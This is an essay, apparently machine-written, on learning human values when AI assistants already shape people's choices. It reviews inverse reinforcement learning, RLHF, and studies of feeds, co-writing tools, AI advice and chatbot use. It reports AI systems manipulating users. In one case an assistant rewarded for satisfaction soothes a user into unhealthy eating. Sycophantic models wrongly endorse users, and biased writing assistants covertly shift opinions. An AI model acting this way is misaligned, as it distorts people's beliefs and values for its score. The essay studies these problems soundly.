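# Learning Human Values from People Who Think with AI Assistants

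## What does it mean to learn someone's values when AI already helps them choose?

Value learning is the attempt to find out what people value from their choices, judgments or brains, so that an AI system can act on it. It is part of AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want, and it exists because nobody knows how to write down everything people want. In *The Value Learning Problem* (2015), an early report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Nate Soares argued that a very capable machine will do what its program specifies, which may not be what the programmers meant. A system that could learn what to value might avoid this mismatch.

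Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, describes the plan as watching what the user says and does, inferring the user's preferences, and then trying to make the world better according to those preferences. The learner is the AI system or procedure that infers the preferences.

Recommender systems have influenced people's choices for years by picking the posts, videos or products they see. Assistants built on language models, such as ChatGPT, now also help people decide, write and judge. This complicates learning their values, because some AI, possibly the learner itself, influenced the choices the learner observes.

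### How value learning works

The best-known formal version is inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function, a rule that scores outcomes, and searches for behaviour that scores well. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the behaviour and searches for the reward function that best explains it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out three algorithms for this in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They also found that many reward functions fit the same behaviour, a problem they called degeneracy. For example, a function that scores every outcome zero fits any behaviour, because under it no choice is worse than any other. To choose among the candidates, they used a rule of thumb that favours reward functions under which the observed behaviour scores as far above the alternatives as possible.

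The method also needs an assumption about how well people choose, usually that they choose roughly optimally. A common softer form, Boltzmann rationality, holds that a person picks option *a* with probability proportional to exp(β·R(*a*)), where R(*a*) is the option's reward and β measures how reliably the person picks better options. When β is 0, the choice is random, and when β is large, the person almost always picks the best option.

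Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, loosen this further by letting the person still be learning what is good for them. Their example is someone who tries several film genres before finding that they like thrillers. If an observer knows only that the person's average shortfall from the best available behaviour shrinks towards zero, the observer can learn which option is best for that person, but no method can guarantee recovering the person's full reward function.

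More data would not be enough to determine what people value. Christiano imagines having unlimited computing power and a complete lookup table of what a human would do after any possible sequence of observations, and argues that finding what the human wants would still be a wide-open problem. Predicting behaviour perfectly would let the learner imitate a person perfectly. But to serve people better than they serve themselves, the learner also has to decide which of their choices were mistakes, and the data doesn't label them.

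Chat assistants learn from a different kind of evidence, people's ratings. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the method, known as RLHF. Developers start with a language model that can follow instructions. They collect people's judgments about which of several answers is better and use them to train a reward model, which scores text to predict those judgments. Then they adjust the language model so that its answers score well. RLHF is now one part of a longer training process that also includes practice on tasks with checkable answers. Lambert points out that learning a reward model is closely related to inverse reinforcement learning, although RLHF papers seldom mention the connection. He also notes that RLHF inherits methods developed with fixed rewards, even though a rater's preferences can shift while they label one long batch of examples.

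*Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* (2019), by June Ku, is the most ambitious proposal. It gives code for an imaginary computer of unlimited power that receives a complete causal model of the world and of the adult human brains in it. The code matches each brain with a decision algorithm, which describes the brain in terms of beliefs, preferences and rules for choosing instead of physical states, and derives the person's values from that algorithm. Nobody can run this on a real brain, but it makes clear that somebody has to supply the brains as separate objects, already distinguished from the world around them.

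Every value learner has a boundary between what counts as the person under study and what counts as their surroundings, though it usually goes undiscussed. In inverse reinforcement learning, the engineer sets the boundary by deciding where "actions" come from. In RLHF, it is drawn around the rater who clicks on an answer. When a person decides alone, almost any sensible boundary gives the same result, which is probably why few people have worried about where to draw it.

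### The assumption underneath

These methods use different evidence, but they all treat a person's values as already there for the learner to uncover. This assumption is widespread. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes the preference-based approach as dominant in alignment theory and practice, and lists preference change among the approach's known difficulties. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, write that much of the literature implicitly assumes preferences are "stable, well-defined, and external to the system".

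"Stable" and "external" are separate assumptions, and the second matters more here. People's values change for many reasons unrelated to AI, such as aging, having children, or getting ill. A learner that wrongly assumed stability could in principle catch up by measuring again, but that does not help in the same way if the AI influences what the new measurement finds.

In the film example, Abdel Sadek and colleagues allow the viewer to start out not knowing their own taste, but they still assume that the viewer's true reward function is fixed and that the observer only watches the viewer's choices. A real film recommender also determines which films the viewer gets to try. Someone who never sees a thriller on the front page may never come to like thrillers, and it's not obvious that there was a fact about their taste in thrillers all along.

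### Ana's weekends

Ana decides each week whether to take weekend shifts. She asks her AI assistant, which can see her calendar and her bills, and she usually does what it recommends. Over the past year she has worked most weekends. What can we learn about her values from these choices?

A learner that takes the record at face value will conclude that Ana prefers extra pay to free time. That may be true, but the same record has other possible explanations. Ana might much rather have her weekends but believe, on the assistant's word, that she can't afford them. She might have no strong view and dislike deciding, so that she mainly values not having to make the choice. Or she might have once guarded her weekends and, after a year of following recommendations, come to think of herself as someone who works. This is degeneracy again, with an extra source, because the possible explanations now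 include facts about the assistant as well as facts about Ana.

The weeks when Ana overruled the recommendation help somewhat to show what she values, but there are few of them and they are probably unusual (a wedding, a bad cold). The assistant's occasional recommendations to rest don't help much either. If it recommends work when her bills are high and rest when they are low, her choices will follow her bills whether she cares about money or just defers to the assistant.

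Christiano's lookup table doesn't solve the learner's problem either. It would contain what Ana does after hearing "take the shift" and after hearing "stay home", and it would show that she mostly complies with both. But it wouldn't show whether her compliance is a mistake to correct or sensible delegation.

The assistant can also make Ana's choices better evidence of what she wants. If it reminds her of a bill she had forgotten, her choice after the reminder is better evidence than her choice before it. People have always consulted calendars and friends, and we don't consider a decision less their own because they checked a calendar. So a learner shouldn't throw out every choice the assistant helped with, and in Ana's case doing so would leave very little to learn from.

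We will call Ana a coupled person, meaning someone whose choices regularly depend on what an assistant says or shows. For a coupled person, it matters where we draw the boundary of the decision-maker. If it includes only Ana, the recommendation is a circumstance she responds to, like the weather. If it also includes the assistant, the recommendation is a step in the deliberation, and a record of mostly working weekends accurately reflects what this larger decision-maker chose.

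### What would remain if the assistant went away

Suppose the assistant goes offline on Thursday and Ana has to decide by herself. Some of its influence ends immediately, since she gets no recommendation, and perhaps she stays home. This is current assistance, which influences a choice while Ana is making it and ends when the assistant is gone. Other effects remain. She may have taken on a car loan that assumes the extra income, come to believe that free weekends are a waste, or lost the habit of tracking her budget. Past influence consists of changes an AI has already made to a person's beliefs, habits or values that persist without it.

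In principle, a learner can account for current assistance by observing people without their assistants. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) did this for text labelling. Crowd workers who saw a language model's suggested labels largely adopted them, and comparison with a group that worked without suggestions showed how far the labels had shifted. Ana has no such comparison group. A week without her assistant is also unusual for her, since she has stopped tracking her budget and will choose badly when the assistant that tracked it is gone. Her choice that Thursday reflects both the assistant's past influence and its absence that day.

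Past influence is harder to deal with because it remains after the assistant is removed. Even a perfect brain scan would record it as part of Ana. Ku's follow-up, *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* (2019), includes a safeguard against what Ku calls distortions, meaning changes in value that don't come from the person satisfying their own standards for deciding what to value. But the safeguard applies to simulated futures of the scanned brain, which already includes whatever influence the assistant had on Ana last year.

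### When the learner is also the assistant

So far the learner has only observed, but suppose the system that recommends shifts to Ana also infers her values, and its developer trains it to make her as satisfied as possible over the coming year. It can score well either by working out what Ana wants and helping her get it, or by turning her into someone who is easier to satisfy, such as a person who works every weekend and doesn't mind. The score doesn't distinguish between the two, and training reinforces whatever raises it, so the system could learn to change Ana in this way without any wish to manipulate her.

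*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar hypothetical case. Alice, who has health problems, asks her assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. But the assistant was rewarded in training for her future satisfaction, and it learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than nagging her to eat well, so it supports the unhealthy eating. Alice ends up truly content, though her earlier self might have found the outcome horrifying. The case requires only a system that acts on a person and afterwards gets its reward from that person.

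Ana's assistant may instead come from one company, while a different company's learner studies her shift record to estimate how people trade money against time. If the learner's output never reaches Ana, it has no incentive to change her. Its estimate can still be badly wrong, because it mistakes the effects of the assistant's advice for Ana's own preferences. The evidence is contaminated, and the ordinary remedies for bad data apply: comparison groups, records of what the assistant said, and a better model of how Ana responds to advice. None of these removes the incentive to change Ana when one system both advises her and learns from her choices. A more accurate model of her responses to advice would, if anything, help that system exploit them.

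The separation could break down, since the second company may build its estimates into its own assistant and Ana may switch to it. Even in the separated case, the company that makes Ana's assistant may have its own reasons to steer her, such as keeping her as a subscriber.

### Parents, advertising and books

This problem predates AI. In the mid-twentieth century, the economist John Kenneth Galbraith objected to the standard defence of a consumer economy, that it gives people what they want. Econlib's *John Kenneth Galbraith* quotes him as writing, "One cannot defend production as satisfying wants if that production creates the wants". Much the same objection applies to a value-learning AI if it creates the wants it satisfies.

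Friedrich Hayek replied that hardly any wants originate with the individual. Beyond food, shelter and sex, people learn what to want from what they see around them, so dismissing learned wants as unimportant would mean dismissing the wants for music and literature along with those created by advertising. Hayek seems right that influence alone doesn't discredit a want. Ana may care about money because her parents were short of it, or value free time because of a novel she read at sixteen, but she has no original self that was free of influence. Kanwal and Tran add that societies often approve of shaping preferences on purpose, as in moral education and campaigns against smoking. But Hayek's reply doesn't refute a narrower version of Galbraith's point. If a supplier created a want, satisfying it is poor evidence that the supplier serves people well, even if the want is a good one.

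AI may differ from other influences partly in how closely it adapts to each person. A roadside advertisement is the same for everyone, whereas an assistant with a memory can keep revising its picture of one user, as *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) emphasises. The paper also distinguishes assistants from recommender systems, because assistants generate information, put it in context, and may go on to act for the user. Parents adapt too, and know their children better than any current assistant knows its user, but they mostly aren't optimising a satisfaction score.

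Ana's parents pushed her towards work, and someone else's parents pushed the other way, so some of these influences may cancel out when a learner averages over many people. But if millions of people consult the same model and its advice leans slightly towards taking the shift, the lean doesn't cancel out and appears in the average as something people in general want.

The influence can then feed back into the next model. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) describes a loop in which language models learn from people, influence them, and learn from them again, while developers treat the new preference data as if the earlier model had not influenced it. Books have a similar loop, since authors grow up reading, but it takes a generation. It is hard to tell from outside how strong the loop is in current systems. Lambert notes that nobody has published the balance of human and AI-generated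 preference data behind the latest models, and that applications now collect ratings during everyday use, sometimes for training and sometimes only for evaluation. If Ana gives a thumbs-up to the advice to work on Saturday and her rating is used for training, the next assistant will learn from her something the previous one told her.

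## How far do AI systems already shape what people choose, say and value?

If AI had little influence on people, a value learner could treat that influence as noise. Researchers have tested for it in thousands of people, using real social media feeds, writing assistants and chatbots that give advice. They mostly find an influence, usually a modest one, but the studies measure different things and are easy to overinterpret.

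If Ana sends her manager a message that her assistant drafted, the assistant has influenced what she says. If she works the shift it recommended, it has influenced what she does. To learn whether her opinion also changed, we would have to ask her later, when the assistant isn't there. A value, such as how much she cares about time with friends compared with money, guides her across many situations, so a changed opinion about one shift is not yet a changed value. To show that an AI changed one of Ana's values, a study would have to find the difference in more than one kind of choice, and find it again months later.

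### Switching a feed algorithm off, and switching one on

Academics working with Meta ran some of the best-known field experiments on recommender systems during the 2020 US election and published the results in 2023. They replaced some Facebook and Instagram users' algorithmic feeds with a chronological one, which shows posts from the accounts a person follows, newest first. This changed the political content people saw and made them less engaged with the platforms, but it had no detectable effect on their political attitudes or on polarization.

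The experiment couldn't establish that feed algorithms have little effect on political opinion, because its participants had already been using the algorithm, as Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) point out in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*. If the algorithm changes people's opinions when they first use it and those changes persist, removing it later won't reveal the effect.

The researchers could test this on X, formerly Twitter, because in 2023 its users could choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed. They randomly assigned active US users to one or the other and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks; 4,965 people completed the study. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so the researchers could observe the effects of switching the algorithm on as well as off.

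Switching the algorithm on moved people's opinions in a conservative direction. People who got the algorithm were 4.7 percentage points more likely than those who stayed on the chronological feed to prioritize issues important to Republicans, such as immigration and crime. About 25% of them called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. They were also 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. On an index combining all the questions about policy and current events, the difference was small, at 0.12 standard deviations. Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on any of these attitudes, in line with the Meta result. Neither change affected which party people identified with or how hostile they felt towards the other party.

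The accounts people followed help explain the asymmetry. The algorithm showed users more posts by conservative activists, and some users began following them. A chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a person follows, so these choices would carry over if the user switched back. When the researchers checked the chronological feeds of people they had moved to the algorithm, they found 60% more posts by conservative accounts than in the feeds of people who had never switched. Turning off the algorithm therefore ends its current assistance but leaves its past influence in the user's list of accounts.

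Still, Gauthier and colleagues infer persistence by comparing two groups who differed from the start, rather than by switching the algorithm on and then off for the same people. The users on the chronological feed had actively rejected X's default, and they were older and better educated on average. The asymmetry remained after adjusting for such differences, but the researchers accept that unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control, could explain part of it. The effect also seems to come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' opinions changed little. So the experiment shows a change of opinion over seven weeks on one platform, and gives a plausible reason why it would last.

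People who leave a platform altogether seem to change somewhat. Gauthier and colleagues cite one experiment in which deactivating Facebook in 2018 reduced political polarization. In another, deactivation during the 2020 election lowered self-reported net votes for Trump, but the result missed the significance threshold set in advance. That uncertainty is unfortunate because a vote is an action with consequences.

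In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) left X's algorithm running but changed the ranking of one kind of post. In the summer of 2024, 1,256 American users installed a browser extension that rearranged their feeds as they scrolled. A language model identified political posts that expressed several hostile or antidemocratic attitudes, such as animosity towards the other party or support for undemocratic practices. The extension left feeds unchanged for three days, then spent a week either pushing these posts far down the feed or adding more of them, depending on the group.

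Participants rated how warmly they felt towards supporters of the other party, from 0 to 100 degrees. Those who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare these effects to about three years of change in American society. The estimates are imprecise, with a confidence interval of 0.15 to 4.06 degrees for the warming effect. The hostile posts also made people angrier and sadder while they scrolled, but the researchers found no significant effect on emotions in the survey afterwards.

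Feelings towards the other party changed in this study but not in the study of X's own algorithm, probably because Piccardi and colleagues directly targeted those feelings. Their extension removed about 91% of the hostile posts that people would otherwise have seen, whereas switching between X's two feeds changes many things at once, including how much entertainment people see.

Most participants (74%) noticed no effect on their experience of X. How often they liked and reshared posts, and how long they spent on the site, did not change significantly either. A company that watches only these measures could change how its users feel about the other party without knowing it. Researchers have studied, mostly in simulation, the separate question of whether a feed would learn to change people because doing so raises its score.

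### Text that people approve but didn't write

Much of the evidence available to a value learner is text, such as messages, reviews and posts. *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) measured how AI changes this evidence by having the same people write with and without AI assistance. Across the experiments, 2,939 writers produced political opinion paragraphs and 11,091 readers rated them.

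In the main study, 1,501 British adults each gave their views on three political propositions, such as that the UK should mandate Covid vaccination for everyone eligible. They rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed their reasons as bullet points, and then wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT wrote another paragraph based on the rating, the bullet points or the finished paragraph. The researchers asked the participants to edit the AI's paragraph until it reflected their opinion, then choose which version they would rather use to explain their view to someone.

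Writers edited the AI's paragraph only 23% of the time, and most of those edits were light. In 63% of cases they preferred it to their own. In about half of those cases, they said the AI's version reflected their opinion better than what they had written themselves. Convenience is unlikely to explain the preference, since they had already written their own paragraphs.

Readers who knew nothing about the AI then rated the paragraphs on 29 attributes. On a 100-point scale, the same writers seemed 4.5 points more extreme in their opinions and 7.8 points more confident when they used AI. They also seemed friendlier, more hopeful, less angry, better educated and richer. All three models shifted impressions in much the same directions. The shifts were smaller, but remained, when the model started from the writer's full paragraph.

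AI also made the writers seem more alike. People whose own paragraphs sounded unconfident gained about 18 points of apparent confidence, while those who already sounded confident gained fewer than 3. Anyone trying to learn values from text needs to know how strongly people hold their views, and AI assistance partly hides this.

The AI's paragraphs might be more accurate than some writers' own, since many people struggle to put their views into words and a good ghostwriter may say what they meant. That case is harder to make when the model received only a number between 0 and 100. Every reason in the resulting paragraph then came from the model, which had no information about why the person held the view. Writers still preferred these paragraphs to their own more than half the time.

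The writers objected to some of this when asked in general terms. Most did not want AI to make their political views look more extreme. So the researchers tested warnings on a new group of 669 writers, some of whom had to acknowledge a notice saying, for instance, that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme. The warnings had no reliable effect on how often writers edited the AI's text or preferred it.

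Changing the AI worked better, although instructing it to preserve the writer's stance did not significantly reduce the exaggeration. Röttger and colleagues then had the model produce several drafts and used a predictor, trained on the earlier ratings, to select the one closest to the writer's stance. This cut the exaggeration by 55%, but the share of cases in which writers preferred the AI's text fell from 59% to 49%. The selected drafts also sounded less confident and less clear, and writers like confidence and clarity. A developer who trains on user preferences therefore has little reason to fix the problem.

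These findings show a change in expression. The researchers didn't establish whether the writers' own opinions changed, but they did find effects on readers. In a game with real money, 802 readers entrusted about 1.6p more, out of a possible 20p, to writers of AI-assisted paragraphs. In a separate experiment with 7,996 readers, AI-written paragraphs moved opinions 1.4 points further on a 100-point scale than human-written ones did. The AI-written paragraphs were not significantly more persuasive where the AI had barely changed how the writer came across.

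All the participants were British, and writers might be more careful when the text matters to them, as in a letter to an employer. But if people send these paragraphs out as their own, a learner learning from them will attribute to each writer a confidence that came partly from the model.

### Does writing with AI change what the writer thinks?

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote unaided. The rest saw suggested continuations from GPT-3, an earlier language model, and could accept them word by word. The researchers had set up the model, without telling the participants, to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad.

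People who wrote with a biased assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue its side. The difference remained when all participants later answered a survey without the assistant. In the control group, 35% said social media was good for society, compared with 45% of those whose assistant had favoured it. The shifts were about 0.2 standard deviations in either direction.

Even participants who took four to six minutes to write five sentences leaned towards the assistant's side, though those who wrote quickly were more affected. Some paid participants simply pressed "accept" to finish sooner, but overall, participants wrote 63% of their sentences entirely by themselves. Few noticed the bias, and even when the model's suggestions contradicted their own view, only 30% called them unbalanced.

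The researchers deliberately made the bias strong, so the experiment shows what an assistant could do, which may be more than everyday assistants do. Many people also have no firm opinion about social media. *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) tested more contentious subjects in two experiments with 2,582 people. The final version, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, appeared in March 2026. The subjects included the death penalty, voting rights for felons and standardized testing in schools, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Participants' attitudes again moved towards the AI's position, both in what they wrote and in the survey afterwards, and most were unaware of the bias.

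Two further results suggest that biased suggestions do more than persuade by argument. Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* reports that telling participants about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not reduce the shift in their opinions. Warnings also failed in the study by Röttger and colleagues, but that result concerned only whether people accepted the text. Biased suggestions also moved attitudes more than reading ready-made arguments did, according to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*. One explanation is that people infer their beliefs partly from what they write.

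To study how this happens, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, had 19 people write with a biased assistant, then replayed each session with them and stopped at each suggestion to ask what they had been thinking. They also analysed the logs of 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment. Suggestions appeared after a pause of a second or two, often before the writer had worked out what to say. Writers then stopped thinking of their own points and started judging the AI's. One said, "I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence."

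Writers usually judged the assistant's suggestions by whether they agreed with them, which is an easy test to pass. One participant had planned to write mainly about the benefits of social media but accepted criticisms of it because they "weren't wrong". In the logs, people were more likely to write about a topic if the assistant had suggested it, even after Bhat and colleagues accounted for suggested text that people had accepted directly. Yet the writers interviewed felt fully in control because they could always edit or delete the text.

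They were right that they could delete text. But people would agree with many more sentences than they would think of themselves, and the assistant influences which ones come up. Someone can write a post about misinformation and honestly endorse every line, when without the assistant they would have written about keeping in touch with a sister. A learner that takes the post as a guide to what matters most to its author would draw the wrong conclusion.

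The co-writing experiments surveyed people soon after they wrote, so we don't know whether their new opinions lasted. Two studies of simpler judgments looked for effects beyond a single answer. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023), people classified images in a simulated medical diagnosis with help from a supposed AI that made systematic errors. When they later did the task alone, they made the same kind of errors. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2024) describes a task in which people saw 12 faces and decided whether they looked more happy or more sad overall. They changed their answer in about 33% of the trials in which a biased AI disagreed with them, and working with it made their own judgments more biased. Classifying images doesn't involve people's values, but the first experiment is a small example of past influence,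 in which an AI affects judgments people later make without it.

### Advice on personal problems

Ana's assistant gives her advice, and she usually takes it. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) found that this is common. They had a representative sample of 2,302 people in the UK talk to GPT-4o, then one of the most popular chatbot models, for 20 minutes each. Most discussed a question about their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal question reported following the chatbot's advice.

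More than 60% of participants said they had followed the advice even when it was consequential, hard to reverse or time-consuming. When the model had access to personal details, such as a participant's answers to a questionnaire, the share who said they had followed its advice rose from 73.6% to 77.7%. The gain is small, but an assistant that remembers hundreds of conversations has much more personal information to use.

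The 75.6% figure is self-reported, and some people will have misremembered or said what they thought the researchers hoped to hear. In the control group, where the chatbot also made suggestions, 59.5% reported following them, so part of the 75.6% may reflect a general tendency to say yes. The study also did not include people who thought over the same problem alone or asked a friend, and some participants would surely have booked the doctor's appointment anyway. However, people were more likely to follow advice they found surprising, which is hard to explain if the chatbot mostly repeated plans they already had, although this is only a correlation.

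Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal problem felt slightly worse than those who had chatted about hobbies. At the follow-up there was no difference. People who followed the advice reported feeling better than people who didn't, but this was just as true of advice about hobbies, and people who are ready to make changes may be more likely both to act and to feel better. One short conversation may be too little to improve anyone's life, but we still can't assume that an assistant's advice serves people well because they act on it.

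The study provided less evidence about what kind of advice moves people, though an exploratory analysis linked flattery to following advice. Flattery is part of sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to agree with users or tell them what they want to hear. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) measured how common sycophancy is in 11 widely used models and how it affects people. The models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than humans did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged every one of these posters to be at fault, but the models said they were not in 51% of cases.

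In one experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in such a dispute and read either a sycophantic response or one that agreed with the forum. In another, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own past with a chatbot that the researchers had made either sycophantic or not. Afterward, people who had talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves about one point higher on a seven-point scale of how much they were in the right. They were also about half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes.

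Everyone in these experiments got a response from an AI, so we cannot tell how much the sycophantic version hardened people's views and how much the other version softened them. Cheng and colleagues also measured what people intended to do, not whether they apologized. But the results show that two versions of a chatbot can leave similar people with different judgments about the same kind of quarrel and different plans for dealing with it.

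People rated the sycophantic responses about 9% higher in quality, trusted that model more and were more willing to use it again. A developer who trains on such ratings will tend to get a more sycophantic model. Some of the people giving these ratings also feel surer that they were right after talking to the model.

### A million and a half real conversations

Experiments can isolate causes, but they can't show how often an effect occurs in ordinary use. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Some of the researchers were at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. To protect privacy, the team had language models classify the conversations and summarize groups of similar ones.

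They looked for what they call disempowerment potential, the risk that a conversation leads a user to believe false things, adopt value judgments that aren't really their own, or act against their own values. In a severe case of the second, a user might systematically ask the AI to make moral judgments for them, such as who is in the right. In a severe case of the third, a user might ask the AI what to do at every turn and send the messages it drafts without changing a word.

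Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the AI could seriously distort a user's picture of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed at least moderate potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. Because the low average includes so many coding conversations, it is a poor estimate of the rate in the conversations from which one would most want to learn someone's values.

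Sharma and colleagues searched separately for signs that this potential had led to actual harm. In 0.018% of conversations, about one in 5,600, they found indications that a user had acted against their own values. Some users had sent a partner or relative a message that the AI drafted, then returned to say they regretted it, and some of them said "It wasn't me." These users are valuable witnesses because they compared the AI's words with their sense of what they would have said and noticed a difference.

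Sharma and colleagues found no case in which a user's value judgments had demonstrably been distorted, but they could see only single conversations, and their signs of distortion included expressions of regret. If a year of conversations had changed what someone cares about, that person would probably not regret it. The researchers themselves warn that people can lose touch with their values gradually and realize it only years later, if at all.

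They also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a higher share of thumbs up than average. People tended to like the AI's influence unless they recognized it. Approval was also above average where users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, but it was much lower where there were signs that users had acted against their values, which makes sense because regret is one of those signs.

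Disempowerment potential became more common in these rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not identify the cause. Claude's behaviour may have changed, users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

### How long does any of it last?

The longest exposure in these studies was seven weeks, on X, far less than the year that Ana spent taking her assistant's advice. The advice study followed up after two or three weeks but tested a single conversation, and the co-writing experiments lasted minutes. Small effects found over such short periods could later fade or add up, and there are hints of both. The anger that hostile posts provoked on X had gone by the final survey, and so had the dip in mood after discussing a personal problem. But people on X kept following the accounts they had found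 through the algorithm, and people who talked to a sycophantic chatbot were more willing to use it again.

The studies also provide little evidence about values in the sense of principles that guide someone across many situations. They measured opinions on particular issues, feelings towards a political party, and intentions in a particular quarrel. Policy priorities on X come closest, since they concern what people consider important, but a person's ranking of this month's political issues can change while their deeper commitments stay the same. Party identification, which tends to be more stable, did not change. This might mean that AI has little influence on deep values, or only that seven weeks is too short to change them. If a longer study did find a change, researchers would still have to determine whether the AI had distorted people's values or helped them to grow.

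For such a study, researchers would have to measure people's values before they start using an assistant and again a year or more later, and compare them with similar people who never start. Taking assistants away from regular users for a month would not be enough, since any past influence would remain. Hundreds of millions of people already write with AI, as Röttger and colleagues note, so people who never start are getting harder to find.

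## If an AI shaped the choices, what do the inferred values describe?

Value learning becomes circular when an AI influences a person's choices and a learner then treats those choices as evidence of what the person wants. The inferred values may then partly describe the AI. This can happen even if the assistant is designed only to help and the learner only to be accurate. Circularity isn't always harmful, and some invented numbers for Ana's weekend shifts can show when it is.

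Suppose Ana would take a shift on 30% of weekends if she decided alone. Her assistant always advises her to take it. She follows the advice 75% of the time (about the share of people in the British advice study who said they had followed a chatbot's advice) and otherwise decides as she would alone. She works on 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 82.5% of weekends.

A learner that ignores the advice will infer that Ana prefers working, which is the opposite of the truth. Under Boltzmann rationality, the difference in reward between two options is proportional to the logarithm of the odds of choosing one over the other. The log-odds of working are ln(0.3/0.7), about −0.85, when Ana chooses alone, but ln(0.825/0.175), about +1.55, in the recorded choices. More data would only make the learner more confident in the wrong answer, because Ana does work 82.5% of the time when she has the advice.

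The learner can't correct the error just by knowing that Ana has an assistant. If she follows advice at rate *f* and would work at rate *p* when left alone, the learner can infer from the record only that *f* + (1 − *f*)*p* = 0.825. The true values satisfy this equation, but so do the values for someone who follows advice half the time and would work on 65% of weekends alone, or someone who ignores advice and chooses to work on 82.5% of weekends.

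Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, proved a similar result for cognitive biases. In their model, a person repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs and learns from the results. The person misperceives some results in a fixed way, for example by registering some failures as successes. For every such person, there is an unbiased person in a different environment who would behave identically. Someone who sees only the choices can do no better than guess which of the two they are watching, however long they watch.

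### Varying the advice

Now suppose the assistant flips a coin each week to decide what to recommend. Ana works on 82.5% of the weekends when it recommends a shift and on 7.5% of those when it recommends rest. The learner can subtract the second rate from the first to find that she follows advice 75% of the time. The 7.5% must come from the other quarter of weekends, when she decides for herself, so the learner can infer that she works on 0.075/0.25 = 30% of those.

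*Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (Krauth, Wang and Jordan, 2022) applies the same idea to recommender systems. In its example, one user likes drama and horror films, and another likes drama and science fiction. If the system shows both of them a drama, both rate it highly, so it shows them more dramas and infers that they have the same taste. Random recommendations would eventually reveal the difference but would make the service worse. The researchers instead weight each past rating in training according to how likely the system was to recommend that item, which it can calculate from its own records. In simulations, this improved recommendations more than earlier corrections did.

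A developer who wants to learn from Ana should therefore log each recommendation the assistant made and how likely the assistant was to make it. Logs alone won't help if the assistant has always recommended work, because they will include no weekends on which it advised her to rest.

The coin flip has limits too. The calculation assumes that Ana is as ready to follow advice to rest as advice to work. Someone with no preference either way, who follows 85% of recommendations to rest and 65% of recommendations to work, would produce the same 82.5% and 7.5%. Including some weeks without advice would help distinguish the two cases. The estimate is also noisy. After a year of weekly coin flips, Ana's 30% would have a standard error of about 17 percentage points, too large to rule out that she is indifferent. Random advice can also be bad advice. If the assistant told Ana to rest in a week when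 she couldn't pay her rent, she would probably start ignoring it, which would change the rate the learner is measuring.

Randomising also works only for some kinds of influence. Biechy and colleagues consider an observer who deliberately makes a person's chosen option fail several times in a row. An unbiased person gives up on the option, while someone with a strong confirmation bias explains the failures away and keeps choosing it, so the observer can tell them apart. But if a person sees every failure correctly and only overlooks some successes, the observer learns nothing from forcing failures.

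Often the learner's data don't show that the person had AI advice. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed researchers who collect data from online crowd workers, and 44% reported noticing language-model use in their data. Most of these had expected it, but half were unsure what precautions to take.

### When Ana's choices set the next recommendation

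So far, the assistant's advice has not depended on what Ana does. We now assume that the assistant learns from her in rounds, basing its advice in each round on her choices in the previous one. Each round is long enough that she makes each choice at close to its expected rate.

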